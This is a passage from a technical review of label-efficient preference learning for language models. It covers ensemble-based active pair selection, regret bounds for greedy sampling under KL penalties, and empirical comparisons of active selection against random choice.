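Asghari and colleagues give two examples of what the rule selects. One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". In the other example, about a 1933 US order on gold, both responses in the highest-variance pair gave the same answer. One listed reasons and the other quoted the article, so a judge's choice would mostly have revealed a preference about presentation. Both examples used the reward model's initial parameters, before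 the ensemble members had seen any labels, so the members' disagreement came entirely from their random weights.

### Four ways to spend the labels

The experiment used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, with one comparison per prompt. The simulated judge was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. Each label was sampled using the judge's Bradley–Terry probability. Asghari and colleagues chose a judge much larger than the policy because human preferences may also be more complex than anything the policy can represent.

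They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random samples |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random samples |
| Online | A policy updated after every 64 labels | Two of sixteen samples, at random |
| Information-directed | A policy updated after every 64 labels | The highest-variance pair among sixteen samples |

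The same judge then scored each model by its win rate, which is the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the judge prefers the model's response to the starting model's. With 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm reached a win rate that offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to match.

Some of this gain comes from updating the policy during collection. In the win-rate chart, the periodic and online algorithms also do much better than the offline one. They still fall short of the information-directed algorithm, as The Weekly Salt's newsletter review of the study, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, also notes. The gap between the online and information-directed curves best measures how much choosing pairs adds.

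That comparison is well controlled. Both algorithms use the same judge and draw sixteen responses from a policy that they update in almost the same way. The information-directed version has a more complex main head, but Asghari and colleagues found that this head did not help the other algorithms. However, the policy also trains on the pair sent to the judge, so a well-chosen pair could improve the policy directly as well as through the reward model. The result is a clear success for active selection, though *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found no consistent advantage over random choice in online DPO.

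The gap between the offline and online curves is harder to interpret, because the algorithms differ in more than how fresh their responses are. The online policy trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its sixteen responses, whereas the offline policy trains on random pairs. The online policy also trains on a second batch of prompts that receive no labels.

The online algorithms also include what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, a small positive constant added to the training signal for both responses in a pair. Before the nudge is added, the signal for a response is its predicted chance of beating the other, minus one half. If that chance is 70%, the better response gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy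 avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

The tenfold gain therefore belongs to the whole system. Asghari and colleagues do not say how many labels the selection rule saves by itself.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

They also predict that a million labels collected with their algorithm would match a billion collected offline. This 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

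w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each algorithm, where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve crosses 50% and b sets how quickly it approaches 100%. With 200,000 training prompts, the projection extends the information-directed curve to five times as many labels as the experiment allowed, and the offline curve to 5,000 times as many.

The answer depends heavily on the two values of b. At equal win rates, the number of offline labels needed grows like n raised to the ratio of these values. If the gain is tenfold at 20,000 labels, it would reach 1,000-fold at a million with a ratio of about 2.2, but about 230-fold with a ratio of 1.8.

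The formula also assumes that both win rates would approach 100% with enough labels. The projected gain would shrink if the information-directed curve had a lower ceiling, and could become infinite if the offline curve did, because no number of offline labels would be enough. In DeepMind's earlier study of the same idea, every curve appeared to level off.

The measured tenfold gain is much better supported, but it comes from one simulated judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The Weekly Salt questions whether the scaling law would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models.

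### Sixteen samples set the limit

Like best-of-n sampling, this method can only choose among responses that the policy generates. With sixteen samples instead of two, it can show the judge a rare kind of response at most eight times as often as random choice would. If the policy produced such a response once in a million samples, about three would appear among the candidates in the whole experiment.

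When the policy writes candidate responses, it samples each token from only the five most likely, so it never produces a response that requires a lower-ranked token at any point.

The range of candidates changes during training. The policy gets more than 3,000 updates over the 200,000 prompts, and a penalty keeps it close to a running average of its own recent weights instead of the starting model, so it can move far from where it started if it moves gradually. A query can therefore be unlike anything in the labelled data, but it always shows behaviour that the current policy has just produced. The prompts come in a fixed random order, and Asghari and colleagues suggest letting a future version choose those too.

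Letting other models write the candidates also widens the choice. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 models in 12 families and used a similar ensemble to select pairs for a language model to judge. As with UltraFeedback, many of these responses may be unusual for the model being trained.

With this wider pool, Melikidze and colleagues got better results from two rules that favour pairs with a large gap in quality than from choosing the most uncertain pair. One of them, DeltaUCB, adds a margin for uncertainty to one response's estimated reward, subtracts a margin from the other's, and picks the pair with the largest gap. Datasets built with these rules matched or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the labels.

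The conflict with the DeepMind result may come partly from how the two systems use the labels. Melikidze and colleagues train policies directly on the labelled pairs, mainly with DPO, so each pair has to be a good training example as well as a good question. Asghari and colleagues use the labels to fit a reward model, which can then score any response the policy writes. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because the gap-based rules also produced better reward models.

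### The 2024 study and its different rule

DeepMind researchers had tested ensemble-based queries two years earlier in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). They trained only the reward model and kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses, and an exploration rule picked two for a simulated judge to compare. At test time, the system again drew 100 responses and returned the one with the highest predicted reward, so the labels could only improve its choice among Gemini Nano's responses.

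The ensemble had ten members. A penalty that kept each member close to its own random starting weights took the place of separate prior networks.

The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one member at random and takes that member's highest-scoring response, then draws other members until one gives a different response the highest score, which completes the pair. If 30 draws all lead to the same response, it picks the second response at random. A response usually reaches the judge only if at least one member scores it highest of the 100. PSPL used the same idea to choose two policies.

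Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to match the performance that passive exploration reached after 30,000. It also beat a rule that favoured responses with high predicted reward and ignored uncertainty. On one test prompt, the judge preferred one response 57.5% of the time. The ensemble's average prediction at times fell below 50%, but its range of plausible values always extended above 50%, and the average later recovered. The reward model trained without uncertainty estimates still ranked the wrong response higher after 40,000 queries.

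Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the maximum-variance rule that Asghari and colleagues later used. It did very well at first but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that the rule wasted queries on responses already known to be poor, refining the estimates of their rewards even when no refinement could make them the best choice.

The 2026 study does not compare the two rules, so it does not show whether double Thompson sampling would have worked better there too. The variance rule may waste fewer queries when the policy is learning, because poor responses become rarer among the candidates. The policy also has to learn from its worse responses, not just select the best one, so accurate rewards for them matter more than they did in the 2024 study.

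### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

Selecting pairs by disagreement works only if the members' disagreement reflects uncertainty about the judge's preferences. Dwaracherla and colleagues checked this by testing predictions of several comparisons at once. Suppose the data show that a judge has a firm opinion about jokes, but not which way it goes. The learner should give the joking response a 50% chance of winning one comparison and also about a 50% chance of winning two in a row. A single reward model that predicts 50% for each comparison has to predict a 25% chance of winning both.

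The ensemble and the single reward model predicted individual answers about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting answers jointly, so it had captured some epistemic uncertainty. This matters because the judge was very noisy. It would give the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

In a broader test, *RewardUQ* compares ensembles of small heads with three other methods, using models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In the detailed results for two of the smaller models, the predicted probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the upper and lower bounds by less than 1 point.

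The second number is less impressive than it looks because a lower bound counts as wrong only when it is too high, and an upper bound only when it is too low. A model that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks the methods by a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. No method consistently scored best, and larger models gained less than expected, apparently because they were more overconfident.

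Ensembles of small heads did poorly on a general language model but much better on a model that had already trained on 26 million preference pairs. The DeepMind system falls between these cases because its heads sit on a general model that continues to learn from the labels.

In *RewardUQ*, a Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings. It measures uncertainty with the same kind of covariance-based norm that Xiong and colleagues used, applied to the embedding. This older norm may therefore be a good alternative to an ensemble, but *RewardUQ* did not use any of the methods to choose queries or train a policy.

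The variances do not need to be fully calibrated for choosing queries. If every variance were twice as large as it should be, the rule would still select the same pair. An error shared by all members would do more harm. If they had all learned that longer answers are better, they would agree about an absurdly long answer, and the rule would not select it for a query. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) cites earlier evidence that ensemble members can fail together in this way.

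Adding members doesn't solve this problem. By Hahami and colleagues' formula, the typical error in an estimated variance is 47% with ten members and 14% with 100, if the predictions are normally distributed. But this error is measured against an infinitely large ensemble of the same kind, whose members could all make the same mistake.

The form of the labels also matters. Hahami and colleagues warn that calibration suffers when training data record a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same win. DeepMind's simulated judge largely avoids this by sampling each label according to the win probability, so a response with a 51% chance of winning loses almost half of its comparisons. A dataset that records only the majority's choice would not show how strong the preference was.

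Calibration matters much more if a designer also uses the ensemble to restrain the policy. Hahami and colleagues derive a rule that subtracts σ²/(2η) from each predicted reward, where σ is the standard deviation of the members' predictions and η is the coefficient that penalizes departure from the reference policy. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the rule subtracts 0.45. Overstating σ by a factor of two would raise this to 1.8, which might be enough to rule out a good response. Asghari and colleagues apply no such penalty. Their policy follows the point estimate even where the members disagree, and they rely on the judge's next answers to correct it.

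## A proof that greedy sampling can be enough

Asghari and colleagues' system explores only through its choice of pairs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner sometimes doesn't need even that exploration. Their result holds for KL-penalised objectives, because the penalty keeps every policy random enough to produce varied responses. However, the guarantee weakens exponentially as the penalty shrinks.

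### The sampling rule

In each round, the fitted policy and the reference policy each write one response to a random prompt, and a judge picks the better one. The learner refits its estimate to all the judge's choices so far by maximum likelihood, and the next policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective under that estimate. This rule amounts to XPO without its bonus. Wu and colleagues call it greedy sampling because the learner uses the estimate without raising it (optimism) or lowering it (pessimism) where it is uncertain.

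The theorem covers Bradley–Terry judges with rewards between 0 and 1, and also general preference models, which allow cycles. In both cases, the learner chooses among N candidate functions, one of which is correct. For Bradley–Terry judges, the regret over T rounds is at most

(4/η) · exp(2/η + 1) · d · log(NT/δ)

with probability 1 − δ. (Wu and colleagues write η for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so their exp(η) is exp(1/η) in this notation.) The eluder dimension d limits how often two candidates that agree on the earlier comparisons can still disagree on the next one. It also grows slowly with T. For K unrelated responses it is of order K log T, as Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, so the regret really grows like log T squared. For general preferences, the bound has the same form but its largest factor is exp(9/η).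 Ye and colleagues' earlier result for such preferences implied regret of order √T.

Wu and colleagues also analyse a learner that fits its estimate once to an existing dataset. With Bradley–Terry judges, it comes within ε of the best policy after

(6/η) · exp(2/η + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where C is the largest ratio of a pair's probability under the reference policy to its frequency in the dataset. Halving ε doubles this number, whereas it quadruples the bound for Xiong and colleagues' two-policy algorithm.

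### Why no response disappears

Every candidate policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/η), then divides by the average of that factor under the reference policy. If r lies between 0 and 1, both the factor and its average lie between 1 and exp(1/η). Therefore

exp(−1/η) ≤ π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ≤ exp(1/η)

For general preferences, a response's chance of beating the equilibrium policy takes the place of r, and the same limits apply.

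With η = 0.1, exp(1/η) is about 22,000, so a response that the reference policy gives once in 100 attempts can become no rarer than once in 2.2 million. Without a KL penalty, the best policy would always give the top-scoring response, so a learner that followed a wrong estimate might never try the right response again.

The ratio limit is also why the offline dataset needs to cover only the reference policy. Any dataset that covers it also covers every candidate policy, up to the same factor. Song and colleagues' proof that DPO needs global coverage is consistent with this, because ordinary DPO doesn't limit the implied reward of a response outside the dataset.

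### Why the regret grows so slowly

With a KL penalty of weight η, a policy π fitted to estimated rewards falls short of the best policy π* by exactly η · KL(π ‖ π*). Wu and colleagues show that this loss is at most 1/η times the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps. With η = 0.1, a typical error of 0.01 leads to a loss of at most 0.001. After t comparisons, the squared error shrinks roughly like 1/t, so the total loss over T comparisons grows no faster than roughly 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which grows like log T. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the policy from one response to another, so the loss shrinks only like 1/√t and adds up to about √T.

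The exponential factor arises because the learner gets feedback on responses from the policies it has used, but the bound requires the average error under a policy somewhere between the fitted one and the best one. Two candidate policies can depart from the reference policy in opposite directions, so the probabilities they give the same response can differ by a factor of exp(2/η), which is about 485 million at η = 0.1.

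### Testing the result at small η

The numbers show plenty of room between this theorem and Xie and colleagues' lower bound for passive exploration:

| η | Largest probability ratio | Rounds for which online DPO can fail | Factor multiplying d · log(NT/δ) in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | Lower bound does not apply | 80 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | Lower bound does not apply | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁸ | 6 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
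| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 259 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁶ |

Both results can be true because the greedy bound keeps η fixed as T grows, while the lower bound lets η shrink. The logarithmic bound therefore offers little reassurance when the penalty is weak. At η = 0.1, no candidate policy can fall short by more than 2 per round, so regret can never exceed 2T. Even with d and the logarithm set to 1, the greedy bound drops below 2T only after 26 billion rounds.

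Older bounds can be more useful here despite their slower rates. The two-policy algorithm's bound has no factor exponential in 1/η. For 10 features and ε = 0.1, it came to about 930,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. The greedy bound comes to more than 500 billion comparisons to bring the average regret down to 0.1, again with d and the logarithm set to 1.

### Responses the reference policy almost never gives

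Suppose an ordinary response has reward 0 and a rare one, which the reference policy gives once in 22,000 attempts, has reward 1. With η = 0.1, the best policy gives the rare response half of the time. Until a comparison includes both responses, the judge's answers do not favour any estimate over another, and the fitted policy may hardly ever give the rare one. The learner then loses about 0.07 per round. The reference policy's draw should produce the rare response after about 22,000 rounds, by which time the regret is about 1,500. That is large, but far below the limit in the theorem.

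The draw from the reference policy matters in this example. If both responses came from the fitted policy, as in online DPO, an estimate that wrongly gave the rare response a reward of 0 and the ordinary one a reward of 1 would cut the rare response's probability to one in 485 million. An optimistic learner would avoid the wait altogether by assuming that the rare response had reward 1 until the answers ruled that out. About half of its own responses would then be the rare one from the start.

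If the reference policy gives the rare response once in a billion attempts, no candidate policy can give it more than once in 45,000, and finding it would improve the objective by only about 0.000002. The learner can miss it forever while adding almost no regret, even if people would greatly prefer it. The theorem guarantees that greedy sampling finds the best policy near the reference policy, but how much a distant response is worth depends on the objective. A designer who wants such responses has to lower η, which raises the exponential factor.

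The exponent is the range of rewards divided by η, so if rewards spanned 5 units instead of 1, the largest probability ratio at η = 0.1 would be about 5 × 10²¹.

### Can a better proof remove the exponential factor?

Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factors are necessary. The two-response example suggests that part of the factor is necessary, because when the rare response has reference probability exp(−1/η), the wait for it grows like exp(1/η).

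Other algorithms don't need such a factor. Ji and colleagues studied K unrelated responses with numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Their optimistic algorithm has regret of order K(log T)²/η, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than K log T/η in the worst case. If η is below about √(K/T), the penalty hardly matters and the regret is of the usual order, √(KT).

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, extend the comparison to preferences and tighten the analysis of Wu and colleagues' algorithm. They replace d with log T in the bound, because the ratio limit makes every earlier policy's data at least slightly useful for judging every later policy. The factor exp(2/η) remains for Bradley–Terry judges. For general preferences, the factor falls from exp(9/η) to exp(3/η), or to exp(1/η) if d stays in the bound. At η = 0.1, these three factors for general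 preferences are about 10³⁹, 10¹³ and 22,000.

The optimistic algorithm for Bradley–Terry judges has regret of order d/η, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the eluder dimension and η is the penalty. The greedy guarantee is better only if exp(2/η) · log T is smaller than d. Over a million rounds, d must exceed about 100 at η = 1 and about 6.7 billion at η = 0.1. Flexible models can have a very large eluder dimension, so this condition doesn't rule out greedy sampling for language models, but it greatly weakens the theoretical case for greedy sampling when the penalty is small.

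Greedy sampling can also avoid the exponential factor if responses share features, since an answer about a common response then gives information about a rare one. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove a greedy bound of order

d⁴(log T)² / (η · C_min)

where d is now the number of features. The result requires the data to cover the features, and C_min depends on the set of available responses. In the example with two unrelated responses, no such sharing is possible.

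### What the simulations tested

Wu and colleagues simulated prompts as random vectors of five numbers, with six fixed responses and η = 1. For Bradley–Terry judges, they compared greedy sampling with an optimistic method that adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward. For general preferences, the exact enhancer was too hard to compute, so they used a tournament among responses from the fitted policy as the baseline. Regret grew at a similar rate for all methods and was slightly higher for greedy sampling. Greedy sampling also converged with η = 1/2 and 1/3.

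These settings are easy for greedy sampling. If rewards stay between 0 and 1, no response's probability can change by a factor of more than 2.7 at η = 1, or 20 at η = 1/3. However, the published recipe for the rewards would give an average reward of about 3, so the true factors may be larger. With only six responses, any valuable one is probably easy to find.

Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range, from η = 2 down to 0.0005, on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. The learner saw numerical rewards, and each algorithm ran for 5,000 rounds with 10 random seeds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties. As the penalty weakened, greedy sampling could stay concentrated on poor responses, and the optimistic algorithm overtook it. This supports the claim that the two kinds of theorem describe different regimes,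 although the problem is tiny compared with a language model.

### Scoring only the top response

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) argues that logarithmic regret understates how quickly greedy methods learn. KL-regularised regret requires the learner to get every response's probability right. Kang instead uses temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by giving the response the fitted reward model ranks highest rather than the truly best one.

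Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the learner estimates these rewards as 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference policy gives each response half the time. The temperature-zero regret is zero because the learner ranks the responses correctly. With η = 0.1, however, the fitted policy gives the better response 88% of the time, while the optimal policy would do so 99.97% of the time. The fitted policy's KL-regularised shortfall is 0.059.

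In Kang's online algorithm, both responses come from the current policy. The main theorem bounds the total temperature-zero regret by a constant that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. For a single offline fit to comparisons of responses from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the number needed to reach regret ε grows like log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

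The proof assumes that, under every candidate reward function, the best response to almost every prompt beats all others by at least some fixed margin. A candidate that picks the wrong response therefore predicts the judge's answers noticeably worse than the true reward function does. The chance that such a candidate still fits the data best falls exponentially over the rounds, so the sum of these chances is finite.

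This margin is hard to believe for a language model, which can often write two equally good answers that differ by a word. Kang defends it by arguing that people can't reliably distinguish very small differences in reward. That may make near-ties unimportant in practice, but it doesn't make the assumption true. The theorem also requires the correct reward function to be among the candidates. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with an imperfect reward model, selecting more strongly for high-scoring responses eventually made the responses worse.

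Kang's online result does not remove the exponential dependence on η. With pairwise comparisons, the constant includes a factor of order exp(8B/η), where B is the largest size of a reward after subtracting the reference policy's average. At B = 1 and η = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10³⁴, far larger than the factor in Wu and colleagues' bound. In a version for general preferences with M candidates, the chance of a wrong choice after t rounds is at most

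(M − 1) · exp(−κt)

where κ is no larger than exp(−2/η). At η = 0.1, the exponential decline therefore takes at least 485 million rounds to reduce the bound by a factor of e.

Kang's simulations reused Wu and colleagues' design with η = 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The selected problem had a margin of at least 0.27 for all 20,000 possible prompts. Averaged over 50 runs, the temperature-zero regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100, while the policy that collected the answers remained random. In the offline test, an exponential curve accounted for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of the regret, compared with 66% for a curve inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. None of these runs used a penalty weak enough for the exponential factor to matter.

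The offline theorem removes η, because η affects neither which response scores highest nor how the reference policy generated the data. But its constant depends on how often the reference policy produces the responses that distinguish one candidate from another. If the best response appears once in 22,000 attempts, only about one comparison in 11,000 includes it, whichever kind of regret one measures.

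## Tests of active selection against random choice

The theorems about greedy sampling concern how a learner generates responses. Choosing which of those responses a judge sees is a separate step, which researchers can test against random choice from the same candidates. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) reports such a test on online DPO, which found no consistent benefit from active selection. Other researchers have reported large benefits, including a tenfold reduction in labels at DeepMind.

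### Entropy first, then reward gaps

Oh and colleagues tested a two-stage rule adapted from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). The current model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, and the rule keeps the prompts for which the model's entropy is highest. It estimates the entropy from M responses as

H(x) ≈ −(1/M) · Σ log π(aₘ | x)

The selection rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses are each improbable, which usually means that the model could have written many others. Among these prompts, it keeps the pairs of responses with the widest gap in DPO's implied reward. A judge labels those pairs, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. The baseline picks pairs at random from all the candidates.

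The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Each run used 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback or from the harmlessness or helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. The judges were DeBERTa (a small, weak reward model), Beaver (a safety reward model), the stronger Skywork reward model and three versions of GPT-5. In each run, the same judge labelled the pairs and measured the final win rate against the model before DPO. To check general capability, Oh and colleagues measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They ran each combination with three random seeds, and their settings imply about 10,000 labels per run.

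### What the rule gained and lost

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge, and the rule had the higher one in 10. These six combinations show the range, with standard deviations over the three seeds:

| Prompts, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, rule | Capability change, random | Capability change, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
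| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 92.5% ± 2.7 | 72.0% ± 1.9 | −1.56 ± 4.68 | −0.36 ± 0.23 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% ± 2.0 | 43.9% ± 34.1 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
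| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 42.6% ± 22.4 | 61.5% ± 7.0 | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the selection rule offers little or no benefit, but with the best judges it did worse than random choice, which won all six comparisons judged by a version of GPT-5. On UltraFeedback, the three models trained on pairs the rule chose won between 49% and 52% of the time against their own starting point, so by this measure the training made almost no difference.

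The rule's clearest advantage was steadier capability for Gemma-2B on harmlessness prompts. With random choice, the average loss was 9.55 points, which three runs would produce if one lost 28 points and the other two lost less than half a point each. A run can collapse like this and still have a high win rate. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, yet the judge preferred the empty responses to the starting model's more than 70% of the time.

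Oh and colleagues suggest that the rule may reduce variance in fragile settings. Random choice lost more than 9 points on average in six of the 27 combinations, while the rule did so in three. The rule's three large losses all came on UltraFeedback, including one in a combination where random choice lost nothing. With three runs per combination, this is weak evidence that the rule generally protects against large losses.

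The rule also took 181 seconds of GPU time per cycle, about 20.2 times the 9 seconds random choice took. If each cycle labels 64 pairs, the extra time is under three seconds per label, less than a person needs to read two responses. The rule didn't save human labels in these experiments, but if it had, the extra time would hardly matter.

### Why the rule may ask poor questions

Oh and colleagues think random choice does well because the current model's own responses are already relevant. They think a pretrained model mostly needs a change of style, and a random sample provides enough variety for that. Hu and colleagues attribute poor queries in control tasks to query-policy misalignment, but this cannot explain the result here because both selection methods used the current model's responses. Oh and colleagues did not vary the source of the candidates or the strength of the starting model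 enough to test their explanation. They acknowledge that they tried only one selection rule, two datasets and models of at most 7 billion parameters.

A simpler explanation is that neither of the rule's two scores measures epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems would satisfy it, and the entropy stays high even after a judge has compared a thousand poems. The entropy estimate also sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. If the model is equally unsure about every token, a 200-token answer has ten times the entropy of a 20-token one, so the rule favours prompts that call for long answers.

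The second score favours the pairs the model is most confident about, so the judge's answer will usually only confirm the model's prediction. In the first cycle the score cannot distinguish between pairs, because the policy and the reference policy are still identical and every implied gap is zero. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this first cycle as a separate problem and derives guarantees for choosing among the starting model's responses before any feedback exists.

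*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the same implied gap but keeps the pairs where it is small. This method beat all its baselines, including random choice, in 69% of comparisons. The pairs already had labels, so the result concerns which labels to train on, not which to request. It still gives a reason to doubt that choosing the pairs with the widest implied gap is best for DPO.

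The label budget may also have left little room for choosing prompts. With about 10,000 labels and 10,000 prompts, random choice can label nearly every prompt once. A rule that skips some prompts has to label others more than once.

### Four studies that report gains

Melikidze and colleagues used their ActiveUltraFeedback pipeline to create preference datasets by selecting among responses from 30 models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) choose pairs for training a reward model. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) decides which prompts need a judge.

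| Study | Acquisition function | Candidates | Baseline | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Response entropy, then widest implied reward gap | The current model's responses | Random pairs | About 10,000 | Higher win rate in 10 of 27 combinations |
| Melikidze and colleagues | DeltaUCB: widest plausible reward gap | Responses from 30 models | Random pairs | About 60,000 | Average benchmark gain of 12.0 points, against 4.6 |
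| Zhao and Jun | Confidence width minus estimated reward gap | Pairs in an existing dataset | Random pairs and four active rules | Batches of 50 | More accurate reward model; smaller, less certain gains in best-of-8 |
| Cercola and colleagues | Thompson sampling mixed with variance | The current model's responses | Two random responses | 1,400 and 3,500 | Accuracy of 59.7% against 56.1%, and 63.5% against 54.9% |
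| Singhal and colleagues | Disagreement about the best response | 20 responses from the current model | Online DPO | 31,500, against 64,000 | AlpacaEval 2 score of 15.3% against 12.9% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |

### When a wide gap helps

ActiveUltraFeedback provides the best-controlled comparison because Melikidze and colleagues applied nine selection rules to the same prompts. They used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the base model in percentage points.

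| Rule | Pair it selects | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best responses under two sampled reward functions | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | The best under one sampled reward function and the worst under another | 12.7 | 31.2 |
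| DeltaUCB | The widest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a 32-billion and a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DeltaQwen gave the best DPO result without using a judge, since it assumes that the larger model's response is better. Uncertainty therefore can't explain why the gap-based rules work for DPO. They appear to work because one response is much better than the other, which is easy to arrange when the candidates come from models of very different ability. About two thirds of DeltaUCB's lead over random choice came from AlpacaEval 2, and DeltaUCB did no better than random choice on instruction-following.

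With the gap-based rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better DPO results than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The reduction in labels was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match the full dataset without active selection. Random choice also did much better when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods, IPO and SimPO, but only with large datasets.

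### Rules for training a reward model

Zhao and Jun point out that a wide confidence interval does no harm if it already settles which response is better. Their practical rule selects the pair with the highest remaining uncertainty,

D − |g|

where g is the estimated reward gap and the confidence interval runs from g − D to g + D. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2 ± 1.5 and another has 0.2 ± 0.5. The first interval is three times as wide but lies entirely above zero, so its remaining uncertainty is −0.5. The second interval includes zero and scores 0.3, so that pair goes to the judge.

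Zhao and Jun analysed a simple problem with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small true gap ε and the others have a gap of 1. Their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels to rank every pair correctly, while a rule that uses only the interval's width needs d/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But about half of those 200 labels go to a pair where the judge prefers the better response only 52.5% of the time, so a policy that chose the worse one would lose very little. The rule is therefore better suited to a reward model that must rank every pair than to a policy that needs one good response.

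In their main experiment, Zhao and Jun froze a small Gemma 2 model and trained only a linear reward head on its features, using pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Over 50 runs, heads trained on pairs chosen by their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than heads trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other active rules. One of those rules, D-optimal design, which selects only for uncertain directions, did well early and then levelled off. Another, which selects only for small estimated gaps, started slowly and nearly caught up. When the heads were used to pick the best of eight new responses, the results also favoured Zhao and Jun's rule, but some confidence intervals included zero.

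Cercola and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which treats the weights in the reward model's last layer as normally distributed around their fitted values. They pick the first response in each pair by Thompson sampling. The second is the response with the highest weighted average of two scores, one for how likely it is to win and one for how uncertain the outcome would be. With 1,400 labels, all five weightings they tried beat random choice.

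With 3,500 labels, the best weighting gave the uncertainty score no weight, so choosing uncertain comparisons probably did not produce the largest gain. That result comes from one run of a 70-million-parameter model. The random baseline was also less accurate with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which makes the 8.6-point lead unreliable. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy, with another model as the judge, and did not test whether the reward model led to a better policy.

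### Choosing the prompts

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, let the learner choose the prompt as well as the responses. They call this an active contextual dueling bandit, where the context is the prompt and the duel is the comparison. The learner estimates each response's chance of beating a randomly drawn one, with an upper and a lower bound. It then picks the prompt that maximises

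(highest upper bound of any response) − (highest lower bound of any response)

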